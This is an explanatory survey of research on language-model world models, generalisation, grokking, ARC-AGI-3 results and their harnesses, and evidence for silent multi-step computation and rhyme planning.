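But a model can predict an orbit without computing forces. If it can attend to hundreds of earlier positions, it could fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that the set-up made the model less likely to learn Newton's law of gravitation in two ways. First, the original experiment divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each interval its own token, with a random initial vector. The vectors for nearby positions were therefore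 no more alike at first than those for distant ones, and training only partly corrected this. When Liu and colleagues passed a circular orbit through the learned vectors, it came out as four blurred clusters. Newton's law depends on the square of distance, so a network that can't represent distance accurately is unlikely to find it.

The other problem was the length of the context. In Newtonian mechanics, the next position depends only on the current and previous positions if the time steps are short enough. The researchers replaced the tokens with continuous coordinates, added noise to the training inputs to make predictions more stable, and varied how far back the network could attend. They report that networks with long contexts learned to fit ellipses, while those with short contexts learned to represent forces.

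This is good evidence that transformers can learn Newtonian forces from prediction, though they needed a constraint that suits Newton's law particularly well. The original model still failed to learn the law Vafa's team was looking for, and this result suggests it failed because another solution was easier and nothing in its training penalised that solution.

### Situations described in a prompt

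The Othello, Manhattan and orbit networks each trained on a single domain. A general-purpose language model has to build its representation of a new situation from the prompt, and it may give the right answer without having a consistent representation. Vafa and colleagues found this in 2024 when they gave seating puzzles to several models. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues fully determined where three people sat. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it usually gave different answers about which further clues were possible. Its score on compression, which measures this kind of consistency, was only 0.21.

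Robertson and Wolff (2025), in *LLM world models are mental*, borrowed a test from psychology. They gave models diagrams of pulley systems, written as drawing code, and asked for the mechanical advantage, the factor by which a system reduces the force needed to lift a weight. More pulleys often mean a greater advantage, so the researchers added pulleys that redirect the rope without increasing the advantage. Four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, were right between 23% and 26% of the time. Guessing among the five possible values would give 20%.

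The models' estimates rose with the number of pulleys and were largely unaffected by irrelevant details such as the thickness of the rope. Three of the four models seem to have used a rule of thumb, because the true mechanical advantage did not raise their estimates once the researchers had accounted for the number of pulleys and other features. The true value did have a small additional effect on GPT-4o's estimates.

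Two further experiments tested whether the models also took account of how the parts were connected. Given a working system and a random jumble of the same parts, the models picked the working one 81% of the time. The researchers then replaced the jumble with a system that looked properly connected but transferred no force to the weight. Accuracy for GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus fell to 51%, no better than guessing. The earlier success may therefore have depended on cues such as parts that obviously didn't line up.

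Robertson and Wolff suggest that the models represent pulley systems internally, but not in much detail. The results are consistent with this, though the models could also have produced them using a collection of shortcuts, with no representation of the whole system. The experiments measured only the models' answers, and the models date from 2023 and 2024.

Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, examined models' activations as well as their answers. They assigned unrelated words to the squares of a grid and gave four open models (three versions of Gemma 3 and one of OLMo 2) a long random walk, in which each word was next to the previous one on the grid. The models never saw the grid. As the walk got longer, the activations for neighbouring words became more similar, until distances between activations roughly matched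 distances on the grid. Other experiments used words arranged in a line.

The models could usually continue the walk with a valid word when the walk appeared at the start of their own response. They did much worse when it appeared in the user's message, which put a few formatting tokens between the walk and the answer. The activations matched the grid about equally well in both cases, so a poorer representation can't explain the difference.

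However, a model could continue the walk correctly without using a representation of the grid, because an induction head could suggest a word that followed the current one earlier in the walk. The researchers did not edit the grid representation to see whether the next word changed.

Their main task is harder to solve by copying. After the walk, the prompt gives up to ten pairs of words that follow a rule, for instance that the second word is two squares below the first, and the model has to complete a new pair. On four-by-four grids, the open models got about 40% right, both for this rule and for a one-step rule. For the one-step rule, that is only slightly better than the roughly 33% they would get by picking any neighbour that appeared in the walk. Picking a neighbour never works for the two-step rule, so the models must have got some of those answers another way.

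To check whether the models just couldn't work out the rule, the researchers listed every word with its coordinates instead of making the models infer the grid. Accuracy rose substantially, to over 75% for some models on the smaller grid. The activations also point to a problem with using the grid. The models had encoded the layout during the walk, but much of it was missing from their activations when the same words appeared in the example pairs.

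The reasoning models GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which write out intermediate steps before answering, did better. Some of them had considerable success when the words formed a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. The two Gemini models got nearly everything right when given the coordinates, so they too could follow the rule. When asked to describe the structure behind a walk, they often identified a grid of the right size, but not always, even though the marking didn't check where each word belonged. Telling the reasoning models the size of the grid helped, but didn't make them fully accurate. All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

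### Encoded, used and used flexibly

Lepori and colleagues call a representation "inert" in a given context if researchers can decode it but it doesn't affect the model's response. It is "deployable" if it does affect the response, and "flexibly deployable" if it does so in contexts other than the one that gave rise to it.

Probes can test whether a model encodes a structure, and interventions can test whether the model uses it. Showing that the model uses it flexibly also requires success on a new task, ideally with an intervention there too. Failure is ambiguous unless researchers also check, as with the coordinates, that the model can do the rest of the task.

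The network trained on random Othello games encodes the board and uses it to predict moves, even for boards that cannot arise in a legal game. But Vafa and colleagues found in 2025 that Othello models make little use of the board when they learn something new. The researchers gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the models further on a few labelled games. A model that generalises from the board should give the same label to any two games that end in the same position. Over many random labellings, it should also often give different labels to games that end in different positions.

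The models tended to group boards by their legal next moves rather than by the whole board. This loses much of the position, because two boards can have the same legal moves now and very different ones later. It is still a natural grouping for a network trained only to predict the next legal move. The models that came closer to grouping by the whole board also did better when the researchers trained them on other tasks that depend on the whole board.

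## Skills that generalise and skills that do not

How well a skill generalises depends on how the new cases differ from the training data. The Othello network predicted legal moves in games it had never seen, but it made little use of its internal representation of the board when it had to learn something new.

Memorisation is repeating an answer from the training data. A model that has read "36 + 59 = 95" many times can complete "36 + 59 =" without doing the addition. Interpolation is answering a new case that lies among the trained ones, such as 36 + 59 after training on 36 + 58, 35 + 59 and thousands of similar sums. In compositional generalisation, a model combines things it learned separately. For example, a model that has seen Roman numerals only in dates and chapter headings, and sums only in ordinary digits, has to combine the two skills to add XXXVI and LIX. Generalisation to a new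 kind of task is the most demanding of these, because the model has to work out the procedure during the task. An example is playing an unfamiliar game without instructions and discovering the rules and the goal while playing.

The same question can test memory in one model and composition in another, depending on their training data. Developers of large models rarely publish that data, so outsiders usually have to guess which it tests. Even when the data are known, a network could interpolate by blending similar examples or by applying an exact rule. The best evidence that training can produce an exact rule comes from networks small enough for researchers to reverse-engineer.

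### Modular addition

Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number p. On a 12-hour clock, p is 12. Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock because 9 + 5 = 14, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 12.

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers on tables of operations like this one, with some of the cells left out. The networks soon got every training example right but did no better than chance on the missing cells, as one would expect from memorisation. After much more training, they began to fill in the missing cells correctly, and eventually got them all right. On division modulo 97, the network learned the training examples in under a thousand steps but took nearly a million to get the missing cells right. This delayed jump in accuracy is called grokking.

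In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what such a network had learned. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the possible pairs, and found that it represents each number as an angle around a circle and adds two numbers by adding their angles.

More exactly, the network represents a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b in the same way. Multiplying these together and using a school trigonometry identity gives the angle of the sum:

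$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

A similar identity gives the sine. The network then scores every possible answer c by how closely its angle matches that of the sum:

$$\text{score}(c) = \cos(w(a+b-c)), \qquad w = \frac{2\pi k}{p}$$

The whole number k sets how far around the circle each step goes. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, which happens here exactly when a + b − c is a multiple of p. The network doesn't have to divide or check whether the sum exceeds p, because a full turn around the circle leads back to the start.

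With p = 7, a = 5 and b = 4, the scores are:

| Possible answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Scores for k = 1 and k = 2 added | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

The right answer, 2, scores highest in both rows, but by a much wider margin when the network adds the scores for two values of k. The wider margin matters more when p is large. With p = 113 and k = 1, the nearest wrong answers score 0.998, so a little noise could push one of them above the right answer. The trained transformers in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) used between three and eight frequencies, each corresponding to a different k.

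Nanda's team found the sines and cosines in the network's weights and activations, rather than just fitting a formula to its answers. They then removed particular frequencies to see what happened. These tests also explained the delay. For roughly the first 1,400 passes through the training data, the network memorised the examples. From then until about pass 9,400, accuracy on the missing cells hardly moved, but removing the important frequencies increasingly damaged performance on the training examples, so the network was already building the general method while still relying partly on memory. In the last phase, up to about pass 14,000, it lost the memorised part and accuracy on the missing cells jumped.

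The training procedure included weight decay, which shrinks the weights throughout training. Memorising thousands of separate pairs takes larger weights than the rotation method, so weight decay favours the rotation method once that method works. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, found that the size of the weights explains much of the delay. They produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and removed it on algorithmic tasks. So a delay is neither necessary for a network to learn a rule nor a sign that it has learned one.

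Networks can also learn different rules for the same task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* cites earlier work in which the mechanism depended on the training settings. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces the frequencies a network ends up with to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which training amplifies what the random starting weights already favour.

Nanda's network shows that neural networks can do more than store and blend examples. It learned a rule that gives the right answer for every pair of numbers from 0 to 112. But the rule is very narrow, because the network cannot add modulo 97 and has no token for 114. By the distinctions above, filling in the missing cells of an addition table is closer to interpolation than to composition, even though the network does it with an exact algorithm.

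### How a large model adds 36 and 59

Large language models learn arithmetic from text in which sums are scattered among everything else, and their methods look messier. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model from the experiments on opposites, completes "36 + 59 =". They found two paths running in parallel. One path estimates the size of the answer, combining features for "about 36" and "about 60" into something like "about 92". The other looks only at the last digits, and has a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, which must give a number ending in 5. The only number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. (Asked how it did the sum, Haiku describes carrying the one.)

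The model's addition is partly memorisation, because it seems to have learned the last-digit sums like a times table. But only 100 pairs of last digits cover all 8,100 sums of two two-digit numbers, so the model can answer sums it never saw by combining a memorised last digit with an estimate of the total.

The last-digit features were also active in text that contained no written sums. One was active in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year of publication. The journal began in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36 = 1995, and the last digits to add are again 9 and 6. This is hard to explain as recall of arithmetic exercises. The model has learned a small piece of addition that it can also use in other kinds of text.

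*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) examined individual neurons in several open models and found that the models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a collection of neurons that each respond to a simple pattern. The pattern might be a result within a certain range or with certain digits, and the neuron raises the probability of answers that fit it. One neuron in layer 30, for example, most strongly raises the probability of "5", "005" and "05". No single neuron determines the answer, but their small effects can add up to make the correct answer the most probable. The paper concludes that the models neither memorise sums nor follow one robust algorithm.

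A collection of heuristics can make errors that an algorithm can't. The rotation method works for every pair, but an estimate that is off by six or seven could give 85 or 105 instead of 95. Heuristics also cover only the ranges where training provided enough examples, so accuracy on two-digit sums is poor evidence of accuracy on twenty-digit sums.

### Combining skills

Arithmetic tests a single skill, but a more general argument concerns combinations of skills. In 2023, Sanjeev Arora and Anirudh Goyal published a mathematical account of why larger models get better at using several skills at once. They treat each piece of text as drawing on a handful of skills, and argue that as a model's prediction loss falls, it has to get better at combinations of skills as well as single ones, even when there are too many combinations for the training text to cover. The argument depends on assumptions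 about how skills are distributed over text, so it needs experimental support.

Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Skill-Mix*, designed a test for this. From a list of N skills, the tester picks k at random and asks a model to write a short text that uses all of them. The skills include things like metaphor, self-serving bias and everyday physics. With 100 skills taken five at a time, the number of combinations is:

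$$\binom{100}{5} = \frac{100 \times 99 \times 98 \times 97 \times 96}{5 \times 4 \times 3 \times 2 \times 1} = 75{,}287{,}520$$

The number of possible combinations of k skills from a list of N grows roughly like N to the power k, so Yu and colleagues argue that even for modest k, most requests will call for text unlike anything in the training data. GPT-4 did reasonably well with five skills, which they took as a sign that it was combining skills in ways it had not seen. Some other models did worse than their rankings on popular leaderboards suggested.

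But 75 million combinations is a small number next to trillions of words. The number that appear in the training text depends on how common the skills are. Suppose that a corpus has 100 billion short passages and that each skill appears in one passage in a hundred, independently of the others. Any particular set of five would then appear together in about ten passages. If each skill appears in only one passage in a thousand, fewer than one set in a thousand would appear anywhere. So the counting argument is strong only for rare skills. Skill-Mix also gives the model a topic to write about, which makes an exact match in the training text less likely.

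A bigger reservation is that the skills in a short text hardly interfere with each other. A writer can put a metaphor next to some everyday physics without changing how either works. Adding numbers written in Roman numerals is harder because the result of one skill is the input to the other. Some tasks also require a model to follow a familiar procedure while changing one of its steps.

### Tests that change the rules

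27 + 62 is 89 in ordinary base ten but 100 in base nine. Someone who understands addition can do both, though most people would be slower in base nine. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues used base-nine addition and other altered tasks to separate general skill from familiarity with the usual version of a task. GPT-4 and other models of the time did much worse when the rules changed, though still better than chance. They also asked simple questions to check that the models had understood the new rules, so misreading the instructions doesn't explain most of the drop.

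*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), from a team at Apple, made smaller changes. It turned school maths problems from a popular benchmark into templates and filled in new names and numbers. Many models did worse on the new versions, which suggests that they had partly learned the originals, though GPT-4o's score barely changed. Adding an irrelevant remark had a larger effect, reducing accuracy by up to 65%. One problem asks how many kiwis Oliver has after picking some on each of three days, and mentions that five of them were smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five. This is a failure to generalise, because the model has learned to use every number in a problem. A careless pupil might make the same mistake, since school problems seldom contain numbers that don't matter.

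*Embers of Autoregression*, by McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), linked this kind of failure to next-token prediction. GPT-4 was asked to decode a simple cipher in which every letter moves a fixed distance along the alphabet. It was right 51% of the time when the hidden message was a likely sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one. The procedure is identical in both cases, so a program that applied it exactly would show no difference. The team later tested o1, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models, which was much better overall but still more accurate when the answer was likely.

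In all three studies, the models had some ability that carried over to the new cases, but they also tended towards what was common in training. The studies date from 2023 and 2024, and the only reasoning models tested were early ones, so the scores can't be applied to the models of late 2026. The best recent evidence on unfamiliar rules comes from a different kind of test.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI is a series of benchmarks from the ARC Prize Foundation. In the original version, from 2019, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. According to the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), most AI approaches scored below 20% until 2024. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on the original test and 90.4% on its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2 (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026).

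The foundation questions what these scores show. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) argues that a developer could have a model generate similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the reasoning behind the correct ones. After millions of such puzzles, the private test puzzles would hardly be new to the model. The foundation believes that something like this has happened, whether on purpose or not. Its evidence is a stretch of reasoning in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think refers to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". ARC puzzles use this colour code, but the prompt contained only numbers and did not mention ARC. The model was clearly familiar with the format, though this doesn't prove that it had practised on millions of puzzles.

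ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, uses games in which the player sees a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours and has a few possible actions, but no instructions or stated goal. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols and are designed not to resemble existing video games. The 110 private games deliberately use different mechanics from the 25 public ones. No large benchmark comes closer to testing a new kind of task.

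The score depends on the number of actions as well as on success. If h is the human baseline for a level and a is the number of actions the model took, the model's score for that level is:

$$S = \min\left(1.15, \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

A model that needs 100 actions where the baseline is 10 scores (10/100)² = 1%. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the first is worth a fifteenth of the total. A model that matched the baseline on the first level of every game and then got stuck would score about 6.7%.

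Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on ARC-AGI-3 at release, 0.50%, according to the revised paper of April 2026. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gave the best score at launch as 0.37%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. So the models were failing even the opening levels, or needed far too many actions to pass them.

The foundation reports that people can solve 100% of the games, but it kept only the games that at least two of their ten testers finished. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

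Scores then rose quickly. All the results below are for 55 private games that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models.

| Model | Date | Set-up | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | Official, minimal | 0.50% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | Official, minimal | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum reasoning | September 2026 | Standard harness | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high reasoning | September 2026 | Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

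### What the harness contributes

A harness is the software that connects a model to a task. It controls what the model sees at each turn and what carries over to the next. The difference between 62.7% and 99.9% comes mainly from the harness, so it is unclear how much the model itself contributed to the higher figure.

Some harnesses clearly contain the designer's own knowledge of the games. *ARC-AGI-3* describes one that designers at Duke University developed on a few public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but stayed at 0.0% on another. The success on the first game shows that the model could read the grid and choose actions, but people had to supply the strategy.

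The Provider Adapter harness doesn't supply any strategy. It lets the model keep its private reasoning between requests, and it shortens long conversations by compaction, which preserves what matters from the earlier part. The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and short notes. When the record grew too long, the harness also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI changed both settings in its own experiments in July, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

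Chollet accepts this kind of help. He rules out harnesses made for the benchmark but allows general settings available to every customer, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports. That seems to be the right rule for testing generalisation. A person who forgot all their thoughts after each move would also do badly at an unfamiliar game, but that wouldn't show that they couldn't learn new rules. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, since it treats them all alike. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also argues that a future AGI, an AI as good as people at acquiring any skill, should manage with the Standard harness alone.

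The results at different reasoning settings support the view that memory was the main obstacle. With the Standard harness, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% across these settings. With the Provider Adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, including the one with no extra reasoning. At the maximum setting, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, so it wasn't trying every possibility until something worked.

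Astra's notes give some idea of how it played. It recorded objects, coordinates and rules in a shorthand it invented for each game. One note reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a plan for moving two coloured mechanisms in order. ARC Prize describes the notes as compact symbolic world models. The notes keep track of a changing situation in text, but the game scores don't show whether Astra's activations contain a matching representation.

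### Was it a new kind of task?

Astra can't have reached 99.9% by remembering solutions, unless the private games leaked. ARC Prize acknowledges a small risk of a leak, because it has to send the games through the companies' systems to test their models. But a leak would have to cover nearly every game to account for the score.

Practice on similar games is a more serious possibility. ARC Prize previewed the format in July 2025, more than a year before Astra's release, and published the full set of public games in March 2026. A developer could have produced thousands of small games with hidden rules and rewarded a model for solving them in few moves. The model would still have to discover the rules of each private game, which is more than interpolating between memorised answers. But training would have taught it what kinds of rules to expect and how to look for them, so the games would no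 longer be a new kind of task.

Claude Opus 5 provides some evidence for this, although it isn't conclusive. It scored 30% on ARC-AGI-3, against about 20% for Anthropic's Fable models. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public, and compares the score with results on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles by Guanghan Ning. On Witness, Opus 5 was statistically tied with Fable 5, and its gain over the older Opus 4.8 was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 wrote out the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on one that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this fits training on data from the same genre, though his test can't identify what Anthropic used.

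The result on a single puzzle could easily be reversed by chance, and ARC Prize attributes the gain to stronger logical reasoning. Both explanations could be true, because training on many games with hidden rules may be how a model gets better at exploring and testing hypotheses. The more important question is how far that improvement extends to other tasks.

The dispute matters for a broader claim in *ARC-AGI-3*. The paper argues that reasoning models succeed only in domains where they already have enough knowledge and where a program can check their answers, whereas human reasoning isn't tied to domain knowledge in this way. Developers can generate as many practice games as they like, and a program can check whether a player has won. If OpenAI trained Astra on such games, its score is consistent with the paper's claim. Otherwise, the score appears to refute the claim, since the designers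 had tried to make prior knowledge useless.

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game that came out after the model's training data ended. But people have written a great deal about the original game, so the model may mostly have adapted known strategies.

Further scores on ARC-AGI-3 would add little evidence, because there was almost no room for improvement after 99.9%. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports a score of 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched in November. Astra's scores on Witness, or on other private games in a format that developers had no chance to prepare for, would be more informative. Astra's advantage over older models should shrink on those games, as Opus 5's did, if practice on similar games explains most of the rise, but should largely remain if Astra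 has become better at working out unfamiliar rules in general.

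## Intermediate steps computed before a word is produced

GPT-6 Astra wrote down rules and coordinates as it played, so anyone can read part of its reasoning. A network can also work through steps without writing them down. In silent multi-step computation, it forms an intermediate result in its activations and uses it to compute a second result before producing the word that depends on both.

A model could also produce the same word by recalling a stored answer or by reasoning in writing. If its training data often included the fact that Austin is the capital of the state containing Dallas, it could link the question directly to "Austin" without representing Texas. If it reasons in writing, it first writes "Dallas is in Texas", and that sentence becomes part of its input. Each run of the network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can take in a row, but written reasoning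 can continue for as long as the model keeps producing text.

Researchers can test whether a model computes unwritten steps or recalls the answer directly by replacing an intermediate result inside the model and keeping the question the same. If the answer depends on that result, the answer should change in a predictable way.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate features that promote naming a capital. The Texas features and the capital-naming features together activate features that promote "Austin".

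When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the ones for naming a capital hardly changed, and Haiku gave the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, Haiku gave an answer that was not a capital.

The researchers then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to find Haiku's features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features in the original prompt and activated the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". The prompt still mentioned Dallas, so a stored link between Dallas and Austin could not have produced California's capital. Some other swaps needed a stronger intervention when the new features did not represent a US state.

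Haiku also seems to use a shortcut in parallel with the two steps, so it partly works out the answer and partly recalls it. Intermediate results also appear in arithmetic. In "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 promote the output "9" by default, but when the context shows that a multiplication follows, they also feed into features that use 9 to reach 27. Lindsey and colleagues call such cases existence proofs, which don't show how often Haiku works this way.

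### Known facts that do not combine

A model may know that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas, yet fail to combine the two facts. To find out why, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on made-up facts, each linking one entity to another as "capital" links Texas to Austin. They divided the facts into two sets. The transformer learned every fact individually, but the two-fact chains in its training used only facts from the first set.

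The network eventually answered new chains from the first set perfectly. It also improved on chains that began with a fact from the second set and ended with one from the first. But it stayed near chance when the second step was a fact it had seen only on its own. In the Dallas question, such a network could give the capital of Texas, but it couldn't use that fact as a second step unless the fact had already been a second step in training, perhaps in a question about Houston.

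Zhang and colleagues trace this failure to where the network looks up facts. The network has identified the intermediate entity by layer 5, so the layers above it must look up the second fact. However, when the network learns a fact in isolation, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only have to convert it into an output, so the upper layers never learn to look up that fact.

To test this explanation, the researchers passed the network's activations through the same four layers twice, so that both steps could use the same stored facts. The network then succeeded on all four kinds of chain. The original network had all the necessary facts, but some were in the wrong layers for the step that needed them.

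Large models are trained on text that combines common facts in many ways, so they probably have this problem mostly with rarer facts. They may also work differently. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions whether they carry out the steps in order from lower to higher layers.

### Work done for later tokens

The steps from Dallas to Austin all help predict the next word. Training can also shape an activation to help predict later words, which Rofin and colleagues call pre-caching. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) contrast this with the breadcrumbs hypothesis, under which the network computes only what helps with the present prediction, and the result happens to be useful at later positions too. For example, representing "keys" as plural helps predict the verb whether it comes next or five words later.

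Wu and colleagues compared ordinary training with "myopic" training to separate the two. In a myopic network, attention can still read the activations at earlier positions, but training does not adjust how the network computes those activations to reduce errors at later positions. Training therefore does not reward the network for computing something useful only later. If the myopic network predicts much worse than an ordinary one, pre-caching matters.

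They first designed a task that demands preparation. At each position n, the network receives a random number x and usually just has to output it. At randomly chosen positions, it has to output this sum instead:

$$y_n = \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i})$$

A small network can't easily compute ten sines at once, but it can compute one at each position and add them up when the sum is needed. Ordinary networks learned to do this, even though the sine of the current number never helps with the current output. When the sum was required at 30% of positions, the ordinary network's error was 0.003, compared with 1.03 for the myopic one. Always answering zero would give an error of 1.26.

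On ordinary text, the difference was small. A 124-million-parameter network, the size of the smallest GPT-2, reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that received no information from earlier positions had a loss of 5.33. The myopic network kept about 94% of the benefit of seeing the earlier text, which favours the breadcrumbs explanation.

In the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap grew with size only from 70 million parameters upwards. These models had ordinary training before the researchers switched some of them to myopic training, so part of the gap may reflect how well they adapted to the switch. The sequences were also only 64 tokens long, which limited how far ahead the models could prepare.

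The effect was much larger for multiplication. When one number had up to four digits and the other up to eight, the ordinary network was right 99% of the time and the myopic network 26%. How much a network prepares for later tokens therefore depends on the task as well as on the network's size.

### A rhyme word before the line

A network can store a sine for later use without representing any particular future output. Rhyming poetry is a better test of planning, because the last word of a line has to rhyme and the words before it have to lead up to it.

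Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Before Haiku had written any of the second line, features for the sound of "grab it" had already activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break. The researchers had expected Haiku to improvise, settling on a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

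The "rabbit" features also affected the words in between by promoting features for making a comparison, which helped to produce "like". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku wrote a different line that ended in "habit". Replacing both candidates with "green", a feature from another poem, also changed the last word, but only if the researchers intervened at the line break.

In a random sample of 25 poems, inserting the feature for "rabbit" or "green" made Haiku end the line with that word 70% of the time. The resulting lines were not always good poetry. For example, after the first line "There once was a bot named Claude", Haiku wrote "who tried to be helpful and green", which doesn't rhyme and barely makes sense. The 70% therefore measures how strongly the feature controls the ending, and is weak evidence of how well Haiku normally plans. The researchers found features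 for a planned word in only about half the poems they examined. Their method may have missed some, or Haiku may not always plan.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, propose two conditions for calling this planning. The model must have an internal representation of a later word or concept that causes it to produce that word, and the same representation must cause it to write a context in which the word fits. Predicting future words from a model's activations is not enough to show planning, because a model counting 0, 2, 4, 6 has predictable future output but needs no plan.

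The second condition is harder to meet. A model that has read "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", and this may be why it writes "Austin" two words later. But it would write "is" first whatever the capital was, so the representation of "Austin" does not affect the words leading up to it. Haiku's "rabbit" features did affect the words leading up to "rabbit", so they meet both conditions.

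This is a modest kind of planning. It doesn't require the model to work out the consequences of several options, have a goal that lasts beyond the line, or be able to report its plan. Lindsey and colleagues say that Haiku considered alternatives, since "rabbit" and "habit" were both active and suppressing one brought out the other. But two candidates can compete without the network computing what would follow from each.

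### Planning in other models

Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen3 models on a shorter form of planning, choosing "a" or "an" to fit the noun that comes next. The sentence "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an", because the likely next noun is "accountant". The smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always chose "a". Only the 14-billion-parameter model, the largest whose features they traced, chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it.

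The researchers found features for the planned noun. Removing these features made the models worse at choosing "an", and boosting them corrected many errors, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Neither change had much effect when the right word was "a". This makes sense if the model chooses "a" by default and needs the noun only to switch to "an".

Couplets gave weaker results. The larger Qwen3 models rhymed more than half the time and often identified a rhyme in advance, but the rhyme word seldom shaped the rest of the line. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) report a similar gap between representing a rhyme and using it. They trained probes on three families of open models and, in the largest model of each family, could read the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. They then replaced those activations with ones from a poem with a different rhyme. If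 the models used the rhyme information stored there, the second line should have switched to the new rhyme.

In Gemma 3 27B, it did so 63% of the time at the most effective layer. The estimate comes from only five pairs of prompts, so the true rate could plausibly be between 48% and 78%. In every other model, including Llama 3.1 70B, the switch had almost no effect. Those models kept taking the rhyme from the last word of the first line, which they can do without planning ahead.

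Even the result for Gemma is weaker than the one for Haiku, because it concerns a rhyme sound and doesn't show that Gemma had picked a particular word or built the line around it. *What's the plan?* (2026) also found that steering at the line break could change the rhyme in Gemma 2 9B but not in Llama 3.1 8B. These models are close in size, so size alone doesn't determine whether a model uses the line break in this way. One Gemma feature was active on words that rhyme with "night" and on the line break after them, but not on the break after the second line, when no further rhyme is due.

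### A path-finding task that defeats next-token training

A common argument that next-token predictors can't plan is that their errors accumulate. If each token has a 1% chance of error, a 200-token response has about an 87% chance of containing at least one error. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, reply that this is a problem with carrying out a plan, and that a program could check for errors and backtrack. They argue that for some tasks, training may fail to teach the model to plan at all.

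Their task uses a star-shaped graph, with several arms leading out from a central node. The prompt lists the connections in random order, then gives the centre and the end of one arm as the start and the goal. Suppose one arm runs 7, 12, 40, 3 and another runs 7, 25, 61, 88. If the goal is 88, the answer is "7, 25, 61, 88". The only hard part is choosing 25 over 12, and an easy way to do that is to trace the path backwards from 88.

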